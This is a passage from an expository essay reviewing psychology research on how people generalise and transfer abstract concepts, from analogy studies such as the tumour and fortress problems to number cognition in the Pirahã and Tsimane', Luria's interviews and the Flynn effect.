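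In a further experiment, new participants first learned the patterns as positions on the screen. They then spent 288 trials learning which position went with each sound or shape. The next day, 29 of 37 participants who did not answer at random recognised newly rotated patterns in sounds, and 36 of 40 recognised them in shapes. Their training had included some quarter-turn rotations, which might have given them the idea. But people who learned to match sounds with shapes instead of positions had seen such rotations too, and most of them answered at random.

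A third version removed rotations from the first day's training. Half of the non-random participants (16 of 32) still recognised rotated sound patterns after learning to link sounds with positions, compared with 1 of 30 who had linked them with shapes. A fourth version replaced the spatial patterns with a filler task but kept the lesson linking features to positions, and 9 of 30 non-random participants succeeded with sounds and 12 of 19 with shapes. The link to physical space seems to explain much of this success, because it let people use a skill they already had with objects.

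### A Sudoku technique from one puzzle

Unlike the lessons in these experiments, the tutorial in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* explained a method. Nam and McClelland (2024) used it to teach a Sudoku technique to 271 people in the United States who had apparently never played. In Sudoku, each row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once.

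The technique finds the one digit that must go in a marked cell. Suppose a player wants to know whether the marked cell in a column must be 1. Three of the column's other cells already contain other digits, three empty ones are in a box that has a 1, and the last two are in rows that have a 1. The column needs a 1 and none of those eight cells can hold it, so it must go in the marked cell. Each puzzle also contained a decoy, such as a 7, that appeared as often as the right digit but could still go in one other cell of the column.

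The tutorial used a single puzzle and did not include a general rule. Participants then did 25 practice puzzles with the marked cell in the same place and saw an explanation after each mistake. Finally, they tried 64 test puzzles, many of which had new digits, had the marked cell in a different place, or were about a row instead of a column.

Only 88 people, or 32%, met the researchers' standard for having learned the technique by the end of practice. Most of the others narrowed the answer down to the right digit and the decoy, then guessed, so they scored about half marks. The standard was strict. Nam and McClelland noted in an earlier version of the paper that another 22 people got more than 75% of the test puzzles right. Counting them raises the share to 41%.

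Those who learned the technique usually did so within 10 practice puzzles, and they applied it well to puzzles that differed from the ones they had practised on. Changing the digits had no measurable effect on their speed or accuracy. Switching between rows and columns lowered accuracy slightly at first, to 85%, and raised the average time from about 20 seconds to 24, but these effects soon shrank.

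The researchers had also trained a neural network built for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It handled new positions perfectly, because its designers had made it treat all positions alike, but it could not solve any puzzles with new digits. The human participants found new digits easier than a switch from columns to rows. Nam and McClelland suggest that schooling explains this, since algebra teaches people to substitute one number for another, while people seldom have to turn a grid on its side.

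None of the 40 people who reported taking neither algebra nor geometry at high school learned the technique to the required standard, compared with 44% of those who had taken both. If everyone had the same 32% chance of success, the probability of all 40 failing would be less than one in a million. Total years of education explained only about 3% of the variation in scores, and added little once the researchers took account of which mathematics courses people had taken.

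This doesn't show that algebra lessons cause the ability. The participants reported their own education, and nobody assigned them to courses at random. People who find abstract rules easy or enjoy puzzles may be more likely to take algebra. The courses were also not enough by themselves, because more than half of those who took both failed to reach the standard.

### Rules and look-alikes

People might also succeed at such tasks by picking up statistical regularities without grasping the rule behind them. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, designed a test to distinguish learning the rule from learning the regularities. Players clicked on tiles in a 7 × 7 grid to find the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In some grids the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as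 forming a rectangle, a pyramid or a symmetrical pattern, or containing two copies of the same shape.

For each rule, the researchers also made look-alike grids that no rule had generated. They trained a network to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other tiles, then started with random grids and repeatedly recoloured one tile at a time according to the network's predictions. In most cases, the results closely matched the rule-based grids in simple statistics, such as the number of red tiles and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour.

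The researchers recruited 800 people, in 16 groups of 50, and each person played 24 grids of one kind. On average, people did much better on the rule-based grids than on the look-alikes. Four types of neural network, which had practised on millions of games, did better on the look-alikes overall. In one follow-up, ten people saw half-finished grids that contained two copies of a shape, and five people clicked on a tile that had to be red under the rule.

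There were exceptions. People did no better on symmetrical grids than on their look-alikes, and the main network did better on rectangles and crosses than on the look-alikes of those shapes. The networks were also small and had trained only on this game, so their failures are weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

The participants had no training on the grids, but they already knew what a rectangle and a pyramid were, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge when they mention people's "rich prior knowledge". The experiment shows that people look for familiar concepts in new material and benefit from finding them. This fits the premise that people handle unfamiliar cases with abstract concepts they already have, but it is not evidence of how often they form new ones.

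### Who generalises, and where the ability comes from

These results contradict the strong claim that people can't generalise out of distribution at all. They also show that many people don't, though the share who succeed depends on who is counted. Dekker and colleagues' figure of 72% excludes 127 of the 605 people they recruited, mostly because they hadn't learned the training cues well enough. If none of those 127 would have generalised, the share falls to about 57%. In the first rotation experiment, the 35 people who succeeded on the screen were 85% of those who weren't guessing and 69% of the whole group.

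People who generalise may differ from those who don't mainly in what they learn during training. In the rotation experiments that removed the shortcut for sounds and shapes, almost nobody mastered the training and then answered at random on the rotated patterns (4 of 152 people in one experiment and 4 of 151 in another). The Sudoku players who learned the technique could nearly always use it elsewhere. But when one feature was enough to sort the training sequences of sounds or shapes, everyone who wasn't guessing relied on one feature and failed on the rotations. Dekker and colleagues' participants could also get through training by memorising nine positions, and more than a quarter of those who passed did not generalise. Thalmann and Schulz likewise conclude that people prefer simple ways of generalising even when these are not the best ones. If so, people who fail on new cases have often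 found an easier rule, and their failure is weak evidence that they could not have found the right one.

People who solve the puzzles reliably are also more likely to be able to state the rule. Nam and McClelland asked participants to explain their method and had two people rate the explanations. Among participants who had just got a puzzle right, 79% of the ratings for reliable solvers judged the explanation valid, compared with 12% for guessers. Stating the rule may help people apply it, or people may be able to state it because they already understand it.

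Nam and McClelland conclude that systematic reasoning is acquired rather than built into the human mind. The Sudoku results are consistent with that, but the other experiments are hard to explain by teaching alone. Participants in Dekker and colleagues' study arranged the 25 cues however they liked before the task began. More than half made something like a grid, and those people later did better on the grid version. A habit of laying things out in rows and columns, which may well come from school, seems to have helped them. But only 8 of 476 people made a polar arrangement, and participants still did better on the polar version.

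The people who recognised rotated paths on the screen had no lesson in rotation either. They could have learned it without a teacher, through at least 18 years of handling and turning objects, so the ability isn't necessarily inborn. All these studies tested adults, who already had years of experience and usually of schooling, so the studies cannot separate what people are born with from what they learn alone or from others. Comparing adults who did and did not go to school would help, as would assigning algebra lessons at random.

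The rotation study comes closest to such an experiment, because the researchers chose what each group would learn. Learning to link sounds to positions made people far more likely to recognise a rotated pattern of sounds than learning to link sounds to shapes did. But most people in the first experiment could already recognise a rotated path without any lesson. In this case at least, people needed both the representation they were taught and an ability they already had.

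## How often people apply a known concept to a new kind of problem

The Sudoku players knew which technique to use because the test puzzles came straight after the practice puzzles and looked much like them. But nobody told the volunteer at the clinic that the crowd had anything to do with a lesson about roads, so she had to make the connection herself. The premise that people solve most unfamiliar problems by applying abstract concepts they already have depends on people regularly making such connections without being prompted.

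Psychologists call the known case the *source* and the new problem the *target*. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) divides analogical transfer into four steps. The solver represents the source and the target, selects the source as relevant, maps its parts onto those of the target, and extends the mapping to reach a solution. The volunteer could have failed at any of these steps. To select the source, she had to remember the road that narrowed and see that it mattered. She then mapped cars onto people and lanes onto staff, and "widen the narrow stretch" became "find a second nurse".

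### The tumour and the fortress

Much of the research on where people fail uses a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. For example, if tissue can survive a dose of 30 and the tumour dies at 100, five rays of 20 kill the tumour and spare the tissue along each path. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and both needed prompting.

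In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) wrote a military story with the same structure. A general needs his whole army to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but they contain mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. He splits the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive at once.

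In one experiment, students could reread the story while they worked on the tumour problem, and were told that it might give them a hint. Of these 47 students, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of the 50 who had no story. Most people could therefore apply the story's solution once they were told that the story might help. They also had to adapt the general's plan a little, since he can divide an army but a doctor may need several ray machines. The match between the two problems also mattered, as the figure fell to 49% when the general in the story sent his men down the same roads to put on a parade.

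Gick and Holyoak then left students to find the source themselves. The students memorised three stories, one of them about the fortress, for what they thought was a recall study. Of the 12 who were told that a story might help with the tumour problem, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it, and 2 of those gave only partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

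Holyoak and Koh put the typical success rates in such experiments at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint. About 10% would have solved the problem anyway, so the story alone helped about 20%, and the story and hint together helped about 65%. By this rough count, fewer than a third of those who could use the story (20 ÷ 65 ≈ 31%) did so without the hint. Most of the others failed to select the story. Even the 20% may be too high, because students who read a story and then get a puzzle in the same session may guess that the two are connected.

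People can also apply a known idea and get a worse answer. In another version of the story, the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested cutting a path to the tumour or pushing a tube through to it, although the problem says that operating is impossible. Among the other students, 43% suggested one of these.

### What helps people notice

People notice a source much more often if it looks like the target. In Holyoak and Koh's problem, an expensive lightbulb has a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass around it, and a weak one would do neither. They gave the problem to 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour problem and whose class had discussed it three to seven days earlier. Without a hint, 81% proposed converging lasers, compared with 10% of a small group who had used other textbooks.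 Of the 18 students who could still solve the tumour problem, 17 had solved the lightbulb problem.

An X-ray resembles a laser far more than it resembles an army. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories of other situations with that feature, and that a memory comes to mind once its total activation is high enough. On this account, a tumour is more likely to remind someone of a hospital than of a fortress. Searching memory by the features that matter to the solution would help, but people who don't yet understand a problem often can't tell which features those are.

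Comparing several sources can reveal these features. In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried to help people learn more from a single story by asking them to summarise it, stating its principle or adding a diagram. According to the abstract, reprinted by CAUSEweb, none of these worked well. But when people described how two stories were alike, they often formed a general schema of the solution, and those with better schemas were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Statements of the principle and diagrams also helped when people had two stories.

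Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether people need to compare two stories or only to read both. They told some students to compare the stories and others just to summarise them. One story was about the fortress, and in the other a fire chief had a circle of people throw buckets of water on a fire at the same time. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up experiment with similar stories.

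| What students read and did | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two analogous stories, compared | 47% | 68% |
| Two analogous stories, not compared | 16% | 74% |
| One analogous and one unrelated story, compared | 16% | 53% |
| One analogous and one unrelated story, not compared | 25% | 30% |
| Two analogous stories, compared, then a 30-minute delay | 11% | 71% |
| Two analogous stories, compared, then a week's delay | 7% | 47% |

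Each group had only 15 to 35 people. Among students who read two analogous stories, comparing them nearly tripled success before the hint but made no clear difference to total success. Comparison therefore seems to have helped students notice the connection more than use it. The benefit disappeared after students spent half an hour on a questionnaire for another study, though most of them could still use the stories once they got the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak improved transfer after a week, but only by using three stories, asking detailed questions about what mattered in them, and rewording the tumour problem to emphasise a feature it shared with the stories.

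Comparing cases also helps people learn practical skills. *Learning and Transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson, 2003) studied novices learning to negotiate. One useful strategy is a contingent contract, in which people who disagree about the future make the deal depend on what happens. For example, a playwright who expects a hit and a theatre that doesn't can agree on a fee that rises with ticket sales. In such experiments, everyone reads the same two cases, but some people compare them while others analyse them one at a time. They then negotiate face to face over something different. Those who compared the cases are typically two to three times as likely to use the strategy. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003), teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than teams with no training.

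The best-established way to promote this kind of transfer is to compare examples while learning, according to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that people may retain what the examples have in common as an abstract schema, especially if it has a label. The volunteer had the word "bottleneck", which somebody else had coined. People thus depend on others, such as good teachers, for the concept and also for the name and well-chosen pairs of examples that make it easier to use.

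### Four cards

In the 1960s, the British psychologist Peter Wason devised a problem that many people fail even though they seem to use the logic it requires every day. People see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

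The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because consonants can have even numbers too. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right, and most people choose the E alone or the E and the 4.

Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards now stood for people and showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose "beer" and "16", while none solved a version with letters and numbers. Both problems have the form "if P, then Q", and both require checking the P and not-Q cards.

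The simplest explanation, that the students remembered cases of under-age drinking, can't be complete, because people also do well with some rules they have never met. In *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989), Leda Cosmides made up a rule that only men with a tattoo could eat cassava root, and about three quarters of her participants chose the right cards. She argued that people evolved a specialised ability to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But Ken Manktelow and David Over found in 1990 that people also do well with a rule about wearing rubber gloves to clear up blood, which involves no cheating. To explain this, defenders of Cosmides' view have to add another specialised ability for dealing with hazards.

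Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, proposed that people learn a general concept of permission from everyday life, in which one must meet a certain condition before doing a certain thing. When they stated a rule in those general terms, without beer or other familiar content, about 60% of participants chose correctly, compared with about 20% for an arbitrary rule about cards. This explanation fits the premise best because people solve a new problem with an abstract concept they already had. If Cosmides is right, they solve it with an ability they didn't get from experience or other people.

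In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual choice of E and 4 isn't a mistake in reasoning. They held that people treat the cards as a way to learn about the world, where most things that rules mention are rare. Suppose 10 of a village's 1,000 people have eaten a certain berry, 20 have a rash, and someone claims the berry always causes the rash. If the claim is true, half of those with a rash have eaten the berry. If the berry and the rash are unrelated, about 1% of them have. Asking someone with a rash (the 4) whether they ate the berry is therefore quite informative. Asking someone without a rash (the 7) reveals very little, because the chance that they ate it is zero if the claim is true and only about 1% if the two are unrelated. On this account, people apply a sensible strategy to a problem it doesn't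 fit, since the rule is only about four cards.

Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues (1986), in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, tested students before and after a university course in logic. The students spent a term learning from an expert what "if" means in logic, but they rarely applied it to the cards, and their choices barely improved. This fits the accounts above, none of which implies that people fail simply because nobody has taught them the logic.

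### The dispute over far transfer

Psychologists were sceptical about transfer long before these experiments. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved much less at estimating other sizes and shapes. They concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share identical elements. Their results were evidence against the common view that studying a subject such as Latin trains the mind in general.

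Douglas Detterman (1993) argued bluntly in a chapter called *The Case for the Prosecution* that transfer is rare. He said that many experiments seem to show it only because the experimenter tells people to use what they have just learned, so they are following instructions. By his standard, the relevant result for the tumour problem is the 20% of people who used the story unprompted. That figure is also the right one for judging the premise, because people facing an unfamiliar problem in ordinary life are seldom told which memory to use.

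In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on whether chess, music and memory training improves other abilities. They found small benefits that tended to shrink in studies with better control groups. In a larger analysis with colleagues in 2019, they found that the effect on abilities unlike those trained was close to zero after allowing for placebo effects and unpublished failures. But Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the music studies and found a small benefit.

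Even if Sala and Gobet are right, we can infer little about the volunteer from their results. Chess lessons are supposed to improve children's mathematics or general intelligence, whereas she used one idea in one new place. A child whose marks don't improve after a year of chess might still recognise a gambit in a business deal.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) thought that researchers kept disagreeing about transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, they described transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern content: what kind of skill someone learned, what change in performance counts as success, and how much they have to recall and recognise unaided. The other six concern context: how much the new situation differs from the old one in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and form (such as written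 or spoken).

The fortress and tumour problems differ greatly in subject matter, but the test kept nearly everything else the same. The students usually stayed in the same room, worked on paper and got the new problem within minutes, yet most still missed the connection. The lightbulb problem came after a longer delay but was much more similar in content to the earlier problem. Both are tests of transfer, but success on one doesn't contradict failure on the other. Barnett and Ceci found few studies that tested transfer across large differences of several kinds at once.

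Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) ran a study that comes close. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, they telephoned students on a statistics course at home, supposedly for a survey about sport. One question asked why the best new baseball players usually do worse in their second year. A statistical answer is that an outstanding first season takes luck as well as skill, and the luck seldom lasts. Students called at the end of the course gave such answers more than twice as often as those called at the start, though still only a minority did. The place, purpose and form of the question all differed from those in the course, and nobody mentioned statistics. Catrambone and Holyoak cite this work as evidence that teaching an abstract rule together with examples can produce substantial transfer without a hint, but the logic course shows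 that it doesn't always do so.

### Analogies in working laboratories

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on and recorded the weekly meetings of leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists used between 3 and 15 analogies in a typical one-hour meeting, without being prompted. If a gene in one virus puzzled them, for instance, they might reason from a similar gene in another. This is the best evidence that transfer is common in real work, but the transfer was usually between similar problems, like Holyoak and Koh's tumour and lightbulb problems. Most of the analogies were to the same organism or another one. Distant analogies were rare, and the scientists mainly used them to explain things to each other.

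Dunbar could count the analogies the biologists made but, unlike Gick and Holyoak, who had supplied the source themselves, he couldn't count the useful ones people missed. The biologists were also experts who knew a huge number of possible sources, and they worked in groups. Suppose each person at a ten-person meeting has an independent 20% chance of noticing a helpful analogy. The probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A laboratory can therefore transfer ideas reliably even if its members seldom do so individually, and most people at the meeting will have learned the analogy from a colleague.

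Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar (2000) tested whether ordinary people could do something similar. In *How Analogies Are Generated*, they asked people to produce their own analogies for a given problem, and most of these had little surface resemblance to it. When other participants had to recall a suitable story from a set they had read earlier, surface resemblance again strongly influenced their choice. People can evidently find distant sources when they search everything they know. But asking people for analogies prompts them to search, much as a hint does, and they can use any source that fits, whereas Gick and Holyoak's students needed one particular story. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can find distant analogies than of how often they look for them unprompted.

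Working out the first solution oneself may not help much either. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 45 students tried to solve the general's problem, and 22 of them thought of dividing the army. They then got the tumour problem and a suggestion that their earlier work might help. Only 9 of the 22 (41%) proposed converging rays, compared with 76% of the students who had read the general's solution. Most had suggested several other plans for the general, which may have made the useful one harder to notice.

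Everyday problems also last longer than experiments, so people may come across the answer later. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave participants analogous cues after they had failed to solve a problem. Without being told about the connection, participants did better than they usually did after unrelated tasks. Gick and Holyoak had found no such benefit when students tried the tumour problem before reading the fortress story, so the evidence is mixed.

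Laboratory tasks probably understate how well people use concepts they know thoroughly. A student who reads a story about a fortress once, supposedly for a recall test, has had far less practice with its idea than an engineer has had with the concept of feedback. But experimenters also make transfer easier by supplying a perfectly matched source minutes before the problem, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Nobody knows which bias is larger, because nobody has tracked people in daily life and counted the occasions when something they knew would have helped.

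The premise is therefore plausible as a description of successes. People who solve an unfamiliar problem often use an idea they already had, especially if the problem looks like an old one or somebody points out the connection. It is much less plausible that having a large stock of concepts is enough, since most people fail to apply something they learned minutes earlier to a problem that looks different. An explanation of human generality based on what people have absorbed must also explain how they think of the right concept at the right time, and part of the answer seems to be that other people prompt them. These failures also make it harder to tell what people lack, because someone who doesn't solve a problem may never have learned the concept it requires, or may know it and not think of it.

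## Which abstract concepts people get from others

Researchers can test whether people need others to give them a concept by studying adults who grew up without being taught it. They have done this mostly with exact number, the concept a goatherd uses when he knows that he has 8 goats and not 7 or 9. *Natural Number and Natural Geometry* (2011) notes that thinkers since Plato have used number and geometry as case studies of abstract concepts, partly because a few postulates can define either one. If people get even such a simple concept from others, it is more plausible that they get most of their concepts that way.

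Everyone starts with some sense of quantity. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) describe two systems that the Harvard psychologist Susan Carey thinks people share with other animals. One keeps exact track of up to three things, so a toddler who sees three toys go into a box and gets two back will search for the third. The other estimates larger quantities, but it can't reliably tell 8 from 9. Researchers disagree about how people get from these two systems to the concept of "exactly eight".

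### Matching without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon who have no words for exact numbers. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reported that they did very badly at matching more than three objects. Their errors grew in proportion to the number of objects, as one would expect if they were estimating. The standard deviation of their answers was about 15% of that number. If such answers follow a bell curve, someone matching 5 objects will be exactly right about half the time, and someone matching 10 about a quarter of the time. The Pirahã made mistakes even when they only had to put one object opposite each of Gordon's, so they may have lacked the idea of an exact quantity.

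*Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) repeated the tests and also examined what the Pirahã number words mean. When the researchers set out spools of thread one at a time, speakers called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", which would leave the Pirahã without a word even for "one". In the main experiment, 14 adults saw some spools and had to lay out the same number of balloons in a line.

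| How the experimenters presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even line, parallel to the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In a parallel line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The participants could match sets exactly as long as they could pair each balloon with a spool in front of them, so they must have understood that one balloon too many was wrong. They began to estimate when they had to keep track of the number from one place or moment to another. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering and comparing quantities, and don't create the concept of exact quantity. They suspect that Gordon's participants made mistakes because he used batteries, which can roll, on an uneven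 surface.

*Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, however, reviews three studies of the Pirahã and treats them as clear evidence that language gives people the ability to recognise quantities above three exactly. In the most recent study, speakers again failed to match larger sets consistently, even in the one-to-one task. The results may conflict because some villagers had earlier practised with number words that an outsider made up for them.

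The Pirahã also have no money or units of measurement, so they may have little use for exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, therefore tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who live among people who count. These adults couldn't hear Spanish and had never learned a sign language, so they communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs and could judge the value of notes and coins. When they held up fingers to show how many things were on a card, they made no mistakes up to three, but above three they were right only 44% of the time, even with no time limit. In matching tasks like those given to the Pirahã, they got 33% of the larger sets right. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91%, because they could count.

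Yet the homesigners seem to have understood that every set has an exact number. In one test, the experimenter put objects in a box, showed their number on her fingers, and then stirred the box, removed an object or doubled the contents. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number hadn't changed, and never when it had. But they had no reliable way to find the new number. Some raised a finger for each object they could see, but none used their fingers this way to match a series of knocks, where it would have helped most. Spaepen and colleagues can't say whether the homesigners needed number words or something else that language provides, because they had no conventional language at all. A tally system or an abacus might have worked as well.

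*Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range* (Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2022) compared people within one culture rather than across cultures. It tested 30 Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, half of whom could count only to some number between 6 and 20, and half past 40. Participants matched lines of pebbles, which the experimenters made longer after a right answer and shorter after a wrong one. When participants had to make their line at right angles to the one they were matching, low-counters began to make mistakes at between 7 and 11 pebbles and high-counters after 28, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*. People switched from exact matching to estimating at or below the highest number they could count to.

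A general lack of practice with numbers would make low-counters worse at matching, but it wouldn't explain why each person's exact matching stopped within the range of their own list of number words. Still, nobody assigned the Tsimane' to learn more or fewer number words, and someone who often has to keep track of 30 things may learn the words for that reason. The low-counters also correctly matched only 70% of the parallel lines of more than five pebbles, which is puzzling if Frank and colleagues' Pirahã participants could do almost the same task nearly perfectly without any number words.

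Findings from other peoples are more mixed. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Indigenous Australian children whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, lack words for high exact numbers. They did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, but used the positions of objects where the Melbourne children used words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers of Awetý, which has exactly 20 number words. They had little formal mathematics teaching, but did about as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on numbers up to 20. The study didn't go past 20, so it can't show whether they are less accurate with numbers they have no words for. The Awetý have also used a knotted string to estimate how long a fishing trip will take, which suggests that people can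 tally days without number words.

People without number words can probably still handle large exact numbers, but they need some other tool to do it, and few seem to make one for themselves.

### From a memorised list to a concept

Children who grow up with number words take a long time to understand them. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey describes how they learn what the words mean, a process she calls "bootstrapping".

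A girl of about two can recite "one, two, three, four, five" as she would a nursery rhyme. If asked for one toy, she gives one, but if asked for three, she grabs a handful. Some months later she learns what "two" means, and after more months "three". Carey thinks she does this by storing an example for each word, such as a pair of things for "two", and applying the word to any set she can pair off with the example. This method relies on the system for small sets, which can't hold five or six things, so she can't learn "six" this way.

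She then notices that moving from "one" to "two" in the list, or from "two" to "three", matches adding one thing to a set. If she infers that the next word *always* means one more, she can work out that "six" means one more than five, although she has no stored example of six. Children usually begin to count out large sets correctly at three and a half or four. Carey and Barner's *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* also argues that children start with small sets, and it disputes the popular theory that they attach number words to their estimates of quantity.

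Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield (2006) objected that the girl's evidence doesn't support this inference. The words "one", "two" and "three" would mean the same in a list that started again after "ten", as the days of the week start again after Sunday. She must already have known that numbers don't start again, which is a large part of what she was supposed to be learning.

Children may also infer less than Carey thought. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner (2012) told children how many things were in a box, added one, and asked which of two numbers was now right. Many who could count out sets correctly still didn't know, so they had learned a procedure without fully understanding why it works.

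The idea that two sets can have exactly the same number also seems to develop in stages. Izard, Streri and Spelke (2014), in *Toward Exact Number*, found that young children can use one-to-one correspondence to check whether a set still has all its members, but not to judge whether two sets are equal in number. In *Counting and the ontogenetic origins of exact equality*, American children aged three to five did a matching task like Gordon's, and those who understood counting did better but still made mistakes. Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, report that children who can count large sets accurately often infer that two equal sets should have the same number word.

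The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that no such process could produce a new concept. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people learn concepts by forming a hypothesis and testing it. Suppose an experimenter calls some cards "flurg", and a volunteer works out that flurg cards are the ones that are red or round. To test that hypothesis, she must already be able to think *red or round*, so she has learned a new word but not a new concept. Likewise, a child who tests whether "seven" means exactly seven must already be able to think of exactly seven. Fodor concluded that learning can't increase what a mind can express, and that a great many concepts must be innate.

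Carey agrees that nobody can test a hypothesis they can't form, but she denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. The girl first memorises "seven" as a meaningless placeholder between "six" and "eight", and it gets its meaning when she connects the list of number words to sets of objects. Until then she can't represent *exactly seven*, because one of her number systems stops at about three and the other can't reliably tell 7 from 8. The philosopher Georges Rey replied that "the next word means one more" looks like the sort of hypothesis Fodor had in mind, and that the girl must be able to think it.

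Fodor may be right that she could express the concept all along, if this means only that she had the materials to build it, but then a great deal of learning consists of building concepts. If it means that she could already think of exactly seven, the Pirahã and the homesigners should have remembered seven things more accurately than they did.

### Answering from someone else's premises

Schooling seems to change how people use concepts they already have. In 1931 and 1932, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, where the government was forcing farmers into collectives and opening schools. He told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there were. Many people who had never been to school wouldn't say, because they had never been to Novaya Zemlya.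 They did better with premises about familiar things such as cotton. People with even a little schooling usually answered.

Luria also asked which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log didn't belong. A schooled person removes the log because the others are tools. An unschooled peasant insisted on keeping it because the tools were no use without wood, even after Luria told him that the other three were alike.

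Luria thought that social change had given people a new, abstract way of thinking. But the villagers who refused to answer often argued, soundly, that they couldn't know the colour of animals they hadn't seen. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) found that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when told that the premises described another planet. This suggests that unschooled people can draw the inference but don't share the convention, taught in schools, of accepting a stranger's premises for the sake of a question.

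The schooled villagers could also read, so either reading or school might have made the difference. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tried to separate the two effects in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), a study of the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which people learn from friends or relatives and use for letters and records. Others learn to read Arabic in Quranic schools, or English in government schools. People who could read only the Vai script did no better on syllogisms than people who couldn't read at all. They did better at a few tasks close to what they used the script for, such as explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it. Those who had been to English-language schools did better on syllogisms, and especially at explaining their answers. Scribner and Cole didn't assign people to school at random, but the results are strong evidence that reading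 alone doesn't teach people to reason in the way Luria tested.

### Rising test scores

The New Zealand researcher James Flynn cited Luria's interviews to explain why scores on intelligence tests have risen. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they periodically reset the scale to keep up with the rise. Flynn found that scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. At that rate, they rise 30 points, or two standard deviations, in a hundred years. By today's norms, about half of the people alive a century ago would score below 70, compared with about 2% now. Flynn didn't believe that half of our great-grandparents had been intellectually disabled, so he looked for a narrower change.

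James Flynn found that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on IQ test questions about what two things have in common, but fewer than 5 on vocabulary, arithmetic or general knowledge. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), he imagined asking what dogs and rabbits have in common. Someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a child today says that both are mammals. He thought school and modern work had taught people to classify things and to take hypothetical questions seriously, which he called putting on "scientific spectacles".

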